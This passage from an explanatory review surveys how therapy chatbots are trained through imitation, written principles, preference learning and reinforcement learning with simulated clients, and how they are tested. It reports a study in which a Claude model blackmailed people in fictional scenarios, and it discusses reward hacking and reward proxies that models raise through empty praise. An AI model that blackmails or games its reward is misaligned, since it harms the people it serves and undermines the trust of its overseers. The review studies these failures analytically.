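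A third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this was because those players' moves were less varied, which left fewer individual mistakes for a vote to remove.

The same reasoning suggests what a developer would gain or lose by copying one celebrity or many ordinary therapists, with the temperature set low:

| What is in the transcripts | Copy of one celebrity | Copy of many ordinary therapists |
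|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |
| One therapist's bad habits | Kept | Mostly removed |
| Mistakes most therapists make | Kept if the celebrity makes them | Kept, and possibly more frequent |
| One therapist's unusual skill | Kept if the words show it | Mostly lost |

Shared mistakes are probably a bigger problem in therapy than in chess, because therapists get so little feedback. If most therapists fail to notice that a client is getting worse, a majority vote among them will miss it too.

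Pooling might also combine different therapists' strengths, which would be useful because most therapists in the Cleveland matching trial were strong in only a few areas. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection and distinguishes it from removing errors. But Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that experts answer at random outside their own specialty, so their errors differ and the specialist's answer is the most common. Therapists who are poor at treating trauma may all make the same mistake, such as steering away from painful memories, and would then outvote the specialist.

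Nobody has measured how many of therapists' mistakes are individual and how many are shared, so we don't know how much pooling would help. But a developer could pool data from many therapists with good outcome records. This would keep some of the benefit of selection, remove individual habits, and avoid relying on one person's reputation.

### The case for imitation

Imitation still has important advantages over training on a score. A model trained to maximise clients' satisfaction ratings might learn to agree constantly if that raises its ratings. Imitation training uses no such score, so it gives the model no incentive to agree more often than the therapist did. As long as a conversation resembles the transcripts, the model's replies should also resemble things a professional has said to a client.

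Imitation also avoids experimenting on clients. Reinforcement learning has to try actions whose effects nobody knows, which is acceptable in chess but dangerous with someone who is suicidal. A model that starts out incompetent may also produce too few good replies to learn from. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning often stalls on harder problems unless the model has first learned from strong demonstrations.

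The imitator can then help to restrain later training. Developers often use an objective of this form for reinforcement learning:

average score of the model's replies − β × distance from the starting model

The distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the starting model imitates competent therapists, the penalty discourages replies that those therapists would be unlikely to give.

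This is a good case for using imitation as a first stage, but general-purpose models can already hold a therapeutic conversation, so they need a competent start less than earlier models did. Imitation can also weaken existing safeguards, even when the examples are harmless. Ren and colleagues found that models became more likely to produce harmful content after training on worked mathematics solutions. And imitating ordinary competent therapists could provide the same advantages as imitating famous ones.

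### Teaching principles and reasons

Developers can also train a model on written principles. The AI company Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to train its Claude models. The document generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, and explains the rules it does set. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgment instead of following a checklist.

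Some evidence suggests that explaining the reasons for behaviour works better than only demonstrating it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a Claude model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goals unethically, for example by blackmailing someone. The model misbehaved 22% of the time before training, and 15% of the time after training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

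The researchers also tried a very different set of examples, in which an AI advises people facing ethical dilemmas. These worked as well as a set of similar situations 28 times as large. Most of the benefit depended on having a model rewrite the advice to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of training on texts about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

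The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports a similar result from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Models followed their intended values better in unfamiliar situations if they were trained on explanations of those values before examples of the behaviour.

These findings suggest that a developer should improve what the model imitates rather than abandon imitation, because the models also learned the explained examples by predicting words. A transcript might show a therapist postponing an exposure exercise, and an added note could explain that the client hadn't slept and would probably have given up. The model could then learn to look for exhaustion instead of copying the postponement.

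Written principles can also include evidence missing from transcripts. A developer could tell the model that trauma-focused therapy has outperformed other therapies for PTSD in trials, or that therapists often fail to notice when clients are getting worse. Client outcomes would then influence the model through the research behind the principles, even though the training objective still didn't include them.

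But Anthropic's researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted and could check for it quickly. A therapist's explanation may be sincere but wrong, and the Vanderbilt therapists followed a carefully reasoned manual but did not clearly help their clients more. A developer could test whether explanations help by training one model on plain transcripts and another on the same transcripts with the therapists' reasons added, then randomly assigning clients to the two models and comparing outcomes.

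## Experiments that train language models on therapists' words

Researchers at Dartmouth College trained a therapy chatbot, Therabot, on filmed sessions, found that it gave poor replies, and replaced the films with dialogues they wrote themselves. The clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began work on Therabot in 2019.

### Three versions of Therabot

The team trained the first version on hundreds of thousands of conversations from internet forums where people discuss their mental health. In a podcast interview, What's Your Problem?'s *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), Jacobson says they started there because earlier research had found better mental health among people with access to such forums, including cancer survivors. When the team told the model they felt depressed and asked what to do, it replied, roughly, that it felt depressed every day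 too, could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

That is a reasonable prediction of what a forum member might write next. Someone who posts about depression may well get a reply from another person who has it, and may take comfort in not being the only one. A chatbot has no such experience to share, so the same words only make the conversation bleaker. There was some evidence that the forums helped people, but copying their replies still failed, probably because what helps people there is each other's company, which a single reply can't provide.

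For the second version, the team used thousands of psychotherapy training videos, which show trainees how therapy should go. Some show real clients who agreed to take part, and others show actors. This was the closest Therabot came to copying exemplary therapy. When the researchers again said they were depressed and asked what to do, the model answered "Mm hmm", and then "go on". Within about five replies, it usually traced the problem to the user's parents. In another interview, on the podcast Depresh Mode, Jacobson adds that the model blamed a mother nobody had mentioned. Clinicians judged about one reply in ten acceptable, meaning suited to the person and clinically appropriate.

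Jacobson thinks the model learned the films' patterns correctly but that the films were the wrong data for a text chat. This fits the model's murmurs, which can help when a therapist is nodding across the room but don't help someone at a keyboard. The Daily Beast instead describes the model as having picked up therapists' bad habits. That better fits the model's blaming a mother nobody had mentioned, which would be poor practice in any medium. Teaching films may also show dramatic interpretations more often than ordinary sessions do.

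The team then wrote its own training data. They read treatment manuals tested in randomised trials, chapter by chapter, and picked out the techniques that would work in a chat. For each technique, they invented a client with a problem and a personality, and wrote both the client's messages and the best replies they could devise. A second team member reviewed every dialogue before it went into training. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on the project. By mid-2022, the team judged about nine in ten of the model's replies to be what they wanted.

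Many of the writers were postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates rather than celebrated therapists. The outcome evidence came from the trials behind the manuals, so the team was selecting treatments, not therapists, by their results. Using these writers fits the evidence that people with little experience can deliver a structured treatment well. However, someone who writes both sides of a conversation can make the client respond just as the manual expects, which real clients do less reliably.

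The team spent the next two years looking for conversations that went wrong. For example, models would readily help users lose weight, even those who might have an eating disorder. Whenever the team found such a gap, they wrote new dialogues to fill it and trained the model again. This resembles DAgger's use of expert corrections. Films of past sessions don't contain such corrections, because the therapists in them never had to respond to the model's mistakes.

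The developers also chose not to copy ordinary assessment practice. A psychologist may interview a new client for hours before starting treatment, but Jacobson says users found it unacceptable when the chatbot asked many questions and gave nothing back. Therabot therefore addresses the person's immediate problem early.

This history is a developer's account of failed versions, not a controlled comparison. The team changed the data over several years in which language models were also improving. Its own members and clinicians rated whether replies were acceptable, not whether anyone recovered. The jump from one in ten to nine in ten is so large that the new data probably explain much of it, but the team might have improved the replies a good deal with less work by deleting the murmurs and rewriting the filmed sessions for text. The second version's failure is good evidence against training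 a text chatbot on raw transcripts of speech, but weaker evidence against any learning from real sessions.

Valley News (2026) reports Heinz as saying that the team trained its own model from scratch. But Jacobson gives a more specific account in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, an interview with Hepburn. He says the clinical trial used Falcon and Llama 2, two existing open models that the team had adapted by "expert supervised fine-tuning", which is imitation training on expert-approved dialogues. The Mental Elf reports that the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list. That comparison cannot show whether the purpose-written dialogues worked better than other training data would have.

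### Imitation against preferences

Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, ran a more controlled experiment on acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), in which every version started from the same model. ACT is a form of cognitive behavioural therapy in which therapists try to change how people relate to painful thoughts instead of getting rid of them. If a client says she is a failure, an ACT therapist might ask her to notice that she is having the thought that she is a failure.

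Tahir created 100 imaginary patients and had a large language model, Mistral-Large, write a 25-turn session for each. The model wrote both the patient's and the therapist's words, so no human therapist supplied the training conversations. It also wrote out its reasoning before each therapist reply. A second model, DeepSeek-Chat, checked the replies and sent back weak ones for revision. Tahir then scored all 100 transcripts for empathy and for how well the therapist followed ACT, and kept the best 50, which gave 1,250 training examples.

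The model to be trained was a version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion adjustable numbers, which is very small by current standards. Tahir trained it in two ways, each with and without the written reasoning. One was imitation training. The other was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which learns from pairs of replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected. In outline, it makes this quantity as high as possible:

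training score = log P(preferred reply) + λ × log σ(log odds of preferred reply − log odds of rejected reply)

P is the typical probability the model gives each word of a reply, and the odds are P ÷ (1 − P). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the comparison counts. If P is 0.2 for the preferred reply and 0.5 for the rejected one, σ comes to 0.2 and its logarithm is −1.6. If training reverses the two probabilities, σ rises to 0.8 and its logarithm to −0.2, so the score improves.

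The first term is ordinary imitation, so ORPO keeps imitation and adds an example of what not to say. For the client who calls herself a failure, the rejected reply might list her achievements to cheer her up. Tahir calls the method reinforcement learning, but the model does not generate its own replies and receive scores for them. He considered a method that does work this way, with language models scoring the replies, but gave it up after training failed repeatedly.

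To test the results, Tahir had each version hold 150 sessions with patients played by another language model, gpt-5-mini. Every version met the same 150 patients. A copy of Mistral-Large, further trained on human ratings, then scored the sessions. The averages were:

| Version | Following ACT | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.26 | 5.45 |
| Original model, told to reason first | 26.87 | 5.29 |
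| Imitation | 22.12 | 4.72 |
| Imitation with reasoning | 24.79 | 5.07 |
| ORPO | 29.48 | 5.76 |
| ORPO with reasoning | 29.56 | 5.68 |

Imitation made the model worse. Imitation without written reasoning lowered the ACT score by 4.1 points compared with the original model, or about 0.7 standard deviations, while ORPO raised it by 3.2 points. The imitation model's scores also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 8.0, compared with 5.0 for ORPO.

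Writing out reasons recovered 2.7 points for the imitation model but made almost no difference to the other two. This partly agrees with Anthropic's finding that models learned more from examples with explanations. Tahir suggests that reasoning supports a model that has only learned by copying, and that a model trained on preferences doesn't need it.

He explains ORPO's success by suggesting that a model learns the content of particular replies from imitation, but learns the therapist's way of working from preferences. He may be right, but he does not say where the rejected replies came from. If they were typical replies from the original model, ORPO had direct information about that model's faults, which imitation lacked. He also thinks that 1,250 examples may have been too few for imitation, and that more varied data would narrow the gap. Therabot is evidence for this, since its developers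 say they also trained it by imitation, on a much larger set of dialogues, and were happy with most of its replies.

The result is also less certain than the 150 sessions per version make it look. The sessions reliably measure how these particular trained models differ, but they don't measure how much the scores would change if Tahir repeated the training. A small model trained on 50 transcripts might score quite differently the second time.

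The judge, Mistral-Large, had also written the training transcripts and could be expected to give higher scores to its own style. That bias can't easily explain why imitation came last, since the imitation model was copying Mistral-Large's words, but it could still have inflated ORPO's lead over the original model. The judge's empathy scores also correlated at 0.84 to 0.87 with three of the four scores for following ACT, which suggests that its scores may all reflect one general impression of each session.

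Most importantly, Tahir selected the training transcripts with the same two rating scales that the judge later used, so the experiment measures how well each training method teaches a model to score highly on those scales. Human therapists' scores for following a therapy method are almost uncorrelated with client outcomes. The simulated patients had no depression to recover from, and each appeared for only one session. The experiment is useful evidence that the training method can matter as much as the examples, but it doesn't show which version of the model would help a client.

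Neither project compared real sessions, dialogues written by people and dialogues written by a model on equal terms. A developer could do this by training three copies of one model, each on a different source, and randomly assigning clients to them. The three training sets would all be typed, contain the same amount of text and cover the same problems. The trial would need about 900 clients, 300 for each copy.

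### Companies that train on therapy records

Companies have far more material than Dartmouth did. Slingshot AI, a New York start-up, released a chatbot called Ash in July 2025. Its *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* describes three stages of training. The model first learns from a very large collection of behavioural health data covering dozens of styles of therapy. One of the company's clinical leaders refers to "training on real therapeutic interactions". Clinicians then adjust the model, for example by teaching it when to challenge someone, and the last stage is reinforcement learning.

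Nebius' *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, a promotional article by the company that rents Slingshot its computers, gives more detail about that last stage. Ash learns to raise a score that combines thousands of comparisons by clinical experts, signals from users such as ratings and whether they return to the app, and the opinion of another language model. The experts' comparisons count most. Nebius says they keep Ash in line with good long-term clinical outcomes, but doesn't list any symptom questionnaire among the score's sources. The experts are therefore predicting what will help, and therapists have a poor record of noticing even whether their own clients are improving. Return visits are also hard to interpret, since people may come back because Ash is helping or stop because they have recovered.

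Talkspace, an American company that offers therapy by video and text message, released a chatbot called Tee in June 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the company built it from about 450 million pieces of data from patients who had consented, including diagnoses, treatment goals, interventions and appointment notes. Unlike transcripts, notes record what the therapist thought was worth writing down. They may supply some of the reasoning that transcripts lack, but they also include the therapist's mistakes about how the client is doing.

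Talkspace also has a source that would avoid Therabot's trouble with speech, because the company has long offered therapy by text, and typed sessions don't need to be converted into chat. Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs* mentions millions of therapeutic interactions on Talkspace's platform over 12 years. If Talkspace also has questionnaire scores for the same clients, it could check which therapists' clients improved before deciding whose messages to use. Neither Talkspace's launch announcement for Tee (Talkspace, 2026) nor Slingshot's for Ash mentions selecting therapists this way.

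Lyra Health's *The Polaris Principles* (2025) comes closest. Lyra, which provides mental health care through employers, says it trains its AI on high-quality data "linked to proven clinical outcomes". It doesn't describe its method. Lyra might have selected sessions whose clients got better, or used material about treatments that did well in trials, as Dartmouth did. Only the first approach would use differences between therapists.

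If a large platform's records aren't selected by outcome, a model trained on them copies many ordinary therapists, including the mistakes most of them share. The psychologist Jonathan Shedler expects something worse. In *Why AI Can’t Replicate Psychotherapy*, he argues that therapy depends on absolute privacy, that no expert would let a company record sessions, and that developers will therefore get data only from poorly trained therapists. "The only thing AI can model is mediocrity," he writes. He is right that therapists who share their sessions are not a random sample, and a client who knows about a recording may hold things back. But his claim about experts is too strong. Perls and Satir both had sessions recorded, and clinical trials routinely record sessions so that raters can score them. He offers no evidence that therapists who refuse recording get better outcomes. A clinic that measures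 outcomes could test this by comparing therapists who agree to be recorded with those who refuse.

Some therapists may be sharing records without realising it. Jacobin's *Your Therapist’s Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* (2025) reports that companies selling automatic note-taking software have contract terms that let them sell patients' therapy records for training other AI. A collection built this way would represent therapists who bought the software to avoid paperwork.

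Privacy also keeps some of the most useful data out of training. Participants in the Therabot trial filled in symptom questionnaires, so the team has conversations paired with outcomes. Heinz told Valley News that the team has never trained on them. It would need every participant's consent, and removing names would not be enough, because readers could often identify people from the details of their lives. He also describes Therabot as optimised towards measures of wellbeing. In Jacobson's accounts of the training, though, wellbeing influences it only through the experts' choice of what to write.

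### Sounding like a particular person

Developers have imitated well-known therapists since the first chatbots. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum designed ELIZA, widely considered the first chatbot, to mimic a conversation with Carl Rogers, the founder of person-centred therapy. ELIZA matched patterns in what people typed and turned their statements into questions. The Daily Beast calls Rogers a shrewd choice, because imitating a therapist who mostly reflects clients' words back to them hid the program's inability to say anything else.

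Users became attached to ELIZA, and some, including Weizenbaum's secretary, insisted that it had real feelings. A few rules were therefore enough to imitate a celebrated therapist's manner convincingly. Nobody had designed ELIZA to deliver therapy, and the attachment does not show whether anyone's symptoms improved.

A modern model can copy a person in much finer detail. The best-designed test of such a copy is *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), in which Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the writings of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. Participants then saw five answers to each question, one by Dennett and four by the model, and tried to pick out his.

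Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Experts on Dennett's work were right about 51% of the time, which was less often than the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. People without that background, who were asked to spot the real philosopher's answer, did little better than chance.

These figures are a good measure of how closely the model's answers resembled Dennett's, because the judges did not know which answers were real and their results can be compared with chance. The judges were not asked whether the model's answers were true or well argued, which the researchers' purpose did not require. An answer could therefore fool an expert on Dennett and still be bad philosophy.

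A developer could test a copy of a celebrated therapist in the same way. The therapist would reply to ten messages from clients, the model would write four replies to each, and former students would try to pick out the therapist's. The test might take an afternoon, and the developer could use a good result as publicity. But the model could pass by reproducing a favourite phrase, as Bandler reproduced Perls's way of talking, and a model that students could easily tell from the therapist might help clients more. To find out whether the model helps clients, the developer would also have to give it to them and measure their symptoms.

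## Experiments that reward ratings and simulated clients

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own conversations instead of people's. Real clients take months to recover, so researchers have mostly used simulated clients, which are language models playing people who seek help. The judge that scores the conversations is usually a language model too. This makes training fast and cheap, but the model learns whatever the simulated client and the judge reward, which may not be what helps people.

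### The training loop

Several recent experiments follow the same steps:

1. The developer gives a language model a client to play, with a history, a problem and a manner, such as guarded or talkative.
2. The model in training has several separate conversations with this client. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. A judge scores each complete conversation.
4. The developer adjusts the model so that what it said in the better conversations becomes more likely, and what it said in the worse ones less likely.

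"Better" here means better than the average for the same client. In group relative policy optimisation, a widely used method, the direction and size of the adjustment depend on this quantity:

advantage = (conversation's score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose the judge rates skill from 0 to 1, and the developer deducts 0.1 if the model ignores a sign of danger. Four conversations with one client might turn out like this:

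| Conversation | Skill | Deduction | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.41 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +1.41 |

The average score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so training moves the model towards D and away from A. The model was more skilful in C than in B, but it missed a danger sign in C, so training doesn't favour C over B.

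Comparing conversations with the same simulated client removes the caseload differences that complicate human therapists' records. The client can start afresh each time, so the scores differ only because of what the model said and randomness in the client and the judge.

The method still doesn't identify which remark led to the score, because every word the model produced in a conversation gets the same advantage. If conversation D included a clumsy question, training makes that question more likely too. Over thousands of conversations, such accidents should mostly cancel out, but training will keep reinforcing any habit that the judge consistently overrates.

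### Rewarding the skills of cognitive therapy

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir et al., 2026) used this loop at Stanford University to teach CBT to a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored each conversation on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to grade human therapists from 0 to 6 on 11 skills, such as setting an agenda, understanding the client and assigning homework.

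To check the judge's scores, two licensed therapists rated 116 conversations between language models and simulated clients. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.56 with the therapists' ratings, nearly as high as the correlation of about 0.58 between the two therapists on conversations they both rated.

The therapists agreed too little for the researchers to use their ratings of two skills, applying CBT techniques and helping clients draw their own conclusions. Both are arguably central to the treatment. The reward covered the other nine skills and subtracted 0.1 for each of four safety failures: giving medical advice, failing to address a crisis, failing to address abuse, and failing to address severe difficulty in daily life.

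That penalty is small. If the reward averages the nine skills, as the description of the training curves suggests, ignoring a suicidal client lowers the reward as much as scoring 0.6 points worse on each skill. The researchers tried larger penalties, but these made training unstable. They therefore chose the penalty because training worked with it, not because clinicians had weighed a missed crisis against skill.

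The main training run used 17,920 practice conversations, took less than four and a half hours and cost about $700. The two therapists then rated 20 conversations from the original model and 20 from the trained one without knowing which was which. Average skill, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.57, or from about 0.9 to 3.4 on the original scale, where 3 is satisfactory. The rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20, although the trained model still failed to address a crisis in about a fifth of conversations. An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, gave a slightly larger rise in skill, from 0.10 to 0.60.

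The model's improvement seems to reflect more than a weakness in one judge. An outside clinician who rated ten conversations of each kind also gave the trained model much higher scores, and so did judges built on two other companies' models. The improvement held with two kinds of simulated client absent from its training. When the researchers inserted CBT jargon into existing conversations, the judge's scores did not rise.

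A judge can rate a model highly for understanding the client even when the model often fails to address a crisis. After training without the safety penalties, the model failed to address a crisis 70% of the time by the judge's count, compared with 60% before any training and 10% with the penalties. Yet its score for understanding the client was 0.87 without the penalties and 0.77 with them.

Huang and colleagues also tested imitation, using a copy of the same starting model and the words of human CBT therapists in the Alexander Street transcripts. The judge's average scores across all 11 skills were:

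| Method | Average skill |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 |
| Imitation of human therapists | 0.14 |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse conversations | 0.31 |
| Better instructions, with no training | 0.47 |
| Reinforcement learning with simulated clients | 0.61 |

Imitation made the model worse, as it had in Tahir's experiment, but this time the training text came from human therapists. The score for understanding the client fell from 0.50 to 0.30. This is some of the most direct evidence against training a chatbot on raw transcripts, but the comparison was uneven. Reinforcement learning optimized the model for the same scale that the judge then used for grading, and imitation did not. The model also had only five replies in each test conversation, while a human therapist has an hour to set an agenda, explore a problem and agree on homework, so five typical remarks from a good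 session might score poorly.

The judge also scored 133 counselling sessions led by human clinicians. It clearly separated the 110 that the dataset's creators had labelled high quality from the 23 they had labelled low quality, with averages of 0.41 and 0.13. But a small model scored higher than the good human counsellors after an afternoon of training. The good sessions lost most of their marks on setting an agenda and assigning homework, which counsellors from other schools of therapy may never do. The scale seems to measure how visibly someone is doing CBT, and human therapists' competence scores barely predict their clients' outcomes.

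Better instructions alone achieved about two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning. In a separate test with the same judge, several larger models given only instructions scored between 0.69 and 0.83. A developer who starts with a strong model may therefore have little left to gain on this scale.

### Rewarding a thorough psychiatric interview

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), at Google and several universities, tested a similar loop with human experts playing patients. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, they trained a model to conduct a first interview, in which a clinician takes a history, considers possible diagnoses and proposes a plan. This is assessment rather than therapy, but it also depends on trust. The simulated patients revealed some important facts only if the model built rapport or asked the right question.

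The judge gave each interview a clinical score from 0 to 1, covering diagnosis, planning, communication and record-keeping. The reward was three times this score, minus penalties for errors. The penalty for recommending a treatment dangerous to the patient was 3 points, enough to cancel out a perfect interview. The penalty was 2 points for missing a warning sign and 1.5 for failing to send someone in acute danger to urgent care (under-triage). These penalties are far heavier than those in the Stanford experiment.

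To test the result, 32 psychiatrists played patients in text conversations covering 60 scenarios. For each scenario, they had one conversation with the trained model and one with the same model before training, under identical instructions. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts, and neither group knew which model was which. The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs (76.7%). The psychiatrists rated its list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68.3% of interviews, compared with 33.3% for the original model.

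The trained model also conducted much longer interviews, with a median of 60 turns compared with 8 for the original model. Eight turns are too few to take a full psychiatric history, so the training may have partly taught the model to keep asking questions. The largest gains were in covering past illnesses and physical symptoms, and the psychiatrists found no reliable difference in how well the two models fostered a relationship. However, the improvement was not clearly larger in scenarios where the gap in length was larger, which is some evidence that length does not explain all of it.

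A psychiatrist playing a role will sit through 60 turns, but a real user can leave, and Therabot's users disliked long questioning.

The study's main safety result comes from a separate test on 256 simulated cases, which the researchers wrote to provoke mistakes. In one example, a patient hides a crisis behind a minor physical complaint. According to a machine judge, the trained model failed to escalate 12.9% of these cases when it should have, down from 30.5% before training, which is a large improvement but still a substantial failure rate. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter on the model's output can block a dangerous prescription but can't detect when the model has failed to ask a necessary question.

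### Rewarding approval and good feelings

A simpler kind of training compares single replies instead of whole conversations. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built a set of 36,000 preferences called PsychoCounsel. They collected about 26,000 messages from clients describing their problems and had four language models reply to each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles that professors of social work and psychiatry had helped write, including empathy, safety and support for the client's independence.

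The preferences therefore come from GPT-4o, not from counsellors. Two therapists checked 200 pairs of replies and agreed with GPT-4o's preference 88.5% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. But the researchers had kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least a point, which are the easiest to judge. The therapists might have agreed much less often on pairs with closer scores, where good judgment matters most.

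The team used these preferences to train a second model to score replies, then used the scores to improve a small Llama model. GPT-4o picked the improved model's replies over its own 87% of the time, or 77% when both were held to a similar length. Therapists also mostly preferred the improved model's replies, but when its length was not limited, they found GPT-4o's replies clearer in 80% of comparisons.

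In some training runs, the win rate rose and then fell. Zhang and colleagues recognise this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. Each training example also ends after one reply, so the training can't take account of what the client says next. A reply that seems warm and perceptive to an onlooker may still make the client go quiet.

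*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, instead bases the reward on the simulated client's feelings. The client has a personality, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the language model playing the client estimates how the reply would make them feel and updates a mood score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final mood score divided by 100.

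After training, a small Qwen model's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of the best much larger models. But the test used the same kind of simulated person as the training, so it mainly measures how well the model learned to raise that simulator's mood scores. On everyday chat, the model's score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1. Wang and colleagues call the mood scores "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change through explicit reasoning. This makes the scores easier to inspect, but they are still a language model's estimate of how a person would feel.

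During training, the model came to use much more praise and empathy, while advice stayed rare. That may be right for a friend, the role the researchers gave it, but a therapist sometimes has to make a client feel worse for a while. A woman who is afraid of dogs will probably be more anxious at the end of a conversation in which she agrees to meet one. A man who keeps asking whether he left the stove on feels better each time someone reassures him, but he will ask again tomorrow. A reward based on the client's mood after ten turns would favour reassurance and discourage exposure.

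*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a reward based on both changes in the simulated client's mood and progress through the stages of counselling. The model receives a larger reward for moving forward when the client is in a good mood, and a penalty for straying from the process. This discourages endless comforting, but it rewards the model for following a prescribed method whether or not that helps the client.

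### Whether simulated clients behave like real ones

Simulated clients tend to be too easy to treat. Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) report in *PatientAct* that current ones reveal too much too soon, accept a therapist's new interpretation without resistance and resolve their central problems in a single session. A model trained on such clients may learn that one good insight is enough to resolve a client's problems. In their simulator, the client protects sensitive subjects and resists in several ways when the therapist approaches those subjects.

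More realistic clients may be harder to learn from, however. Wang and colleagues also trained models with a simulated person who was more reserved and accepted fewer of the model's approaches. The best model trained this way scored 66.4 on the standard test, compared with 79.2 after training with the easier person. Even when tested with the reserved person, it scored 44.7, while the model trained with the easier person scored 59.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved person gives the model too little feedback early on. The group method can have the same problem, because four conversations that fail equally don't show the model how to improve. A developer might start with easy clients and introduce difficult ones later.

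A simulated client can also look realistic overall but be wrong in the details. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated patients' answers on the PHQ-9 and eight other questionnaires with those of real people who had the same total scores. Even though the totals match, the answers to individual questions differ. This makes it risky to use a simulated client's PHQ-9 score as a substitute for a real outcome. Two people who both score 15 may need different help if one can't sleep and the other feels worthless.

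Schmidgall and colleagues' study allows the most informative check, because they ran the same 60 scenarios with both human and simulated patients. They also had the machine judge score the same human-patient transcripts as the psychiatrists. These comparisons show how the results change when a machine replaces only the judge, and when machines replace both the judge and the patient.

On the same transcripts, the machine judge's scores correlated with the psychiatrists' scores at 0.57 to 0.58 for each model. That is similar to the figure in the Stanford study, but the judge was much worse at choosing between the two models' interviews. It preferred the trained model in 55 of the 60 pairs, including all 14 in which the psychiatrists did not. The judge and the psychiatrists agreed no more often than chance would predict.

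Results with simulated and human patients barely correlated on one important measure, the gain from training. The researchers calculated this gain for each scenario by subtracting the original model's score from the trained model's, once with simulated patients and the machine judge, and once with human patients and psychiatrists. The correlation between the two sets of gains was only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.35), so the simulation gave almost no indication of which kinds of patient the model had become better at interviewing.

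Some of this is noise, because only one psychiatrist scored each transcript and a difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score. But the simulated patients seem to be a bigger problem than the machine judge. The correlation between gains was 0.40 when only the judge changed and 0.14 when only the patients changed. The human patients also used a different chat interface, though, which may explain part of the drop.

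The simulation also overestimated the benefit of training. The average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains was 0.71 with human patients and psychiatrists and 2.11 with simulated patients and the machine judge. Because the two results agreed in direction but not in size, a developer could reasonably use such a test to reject a bad model, but not to predict how much a good one will help.

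The model's interviews took a median of 16 turns with simulated patients and 60 with human patients. During training, the penalty for length began at 30 turns and reached its maximum at 40, so a typical interview with a human patient would have incurred the full penalty. Training still improved the interviews with human patients, so simulated clients can evidently be useful for training a model even if they are not realistic enough to measure the result.

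### What the rewards stand for

Each reward is a proxy for something that might help a client, and a model could raise each one without helping:

| Study | What the reward stands for | How a model might raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A competent, safe CBT session | Assign well-designed homework that the client never does |
| Schmidgall and colleagues | A thorough, safe assessment | Ask more questions than a real patient would tolerate |
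| Zhang and colleagues | A reply that experts would approve of | Write replies that sound perceptive but lead nowhere |
| Wang and colleagues | Feeling better by the end of the chat | Praise and reassure |
| *When Clients Stop Following* | Feeling better while counselling moves forward | Move an agreeable client briskly through the stages |

None of these experiments measures lasting change in a real client. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that anyone's symptoms would improve, and Schmidgall and colleagues call for studies that follow real patients over time. The simulated conversations don't cover the week after a session, when a client would try the homework, avoid it or find that it made things worse.

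A developer could extend the simulation by prompting the language model to play the same client a month later and fill in the PHQ-9 again. But the model would have to predict whether the client had recovered, and its prediction would draw heavily on what people have written about therapy. If textbooks describe a certain kind of interpretation as producing breakthroughs, the simulated client may well have a breakthrough after hearing one. Training would then reinforce the profession's existing beliefs, including any that are wrong, just as imitation does.

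## Trials of therapy chatbots with real users

Only trials with real people can show whether a chatbot helps. The best-known trial tested the version of Therabot trained on dialogues written specifically to train it.

### Therabot against a waiting list

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports a trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to four weeks with Therabot and 104 to a waiting list, and measured symptoms after four and eight weeks.

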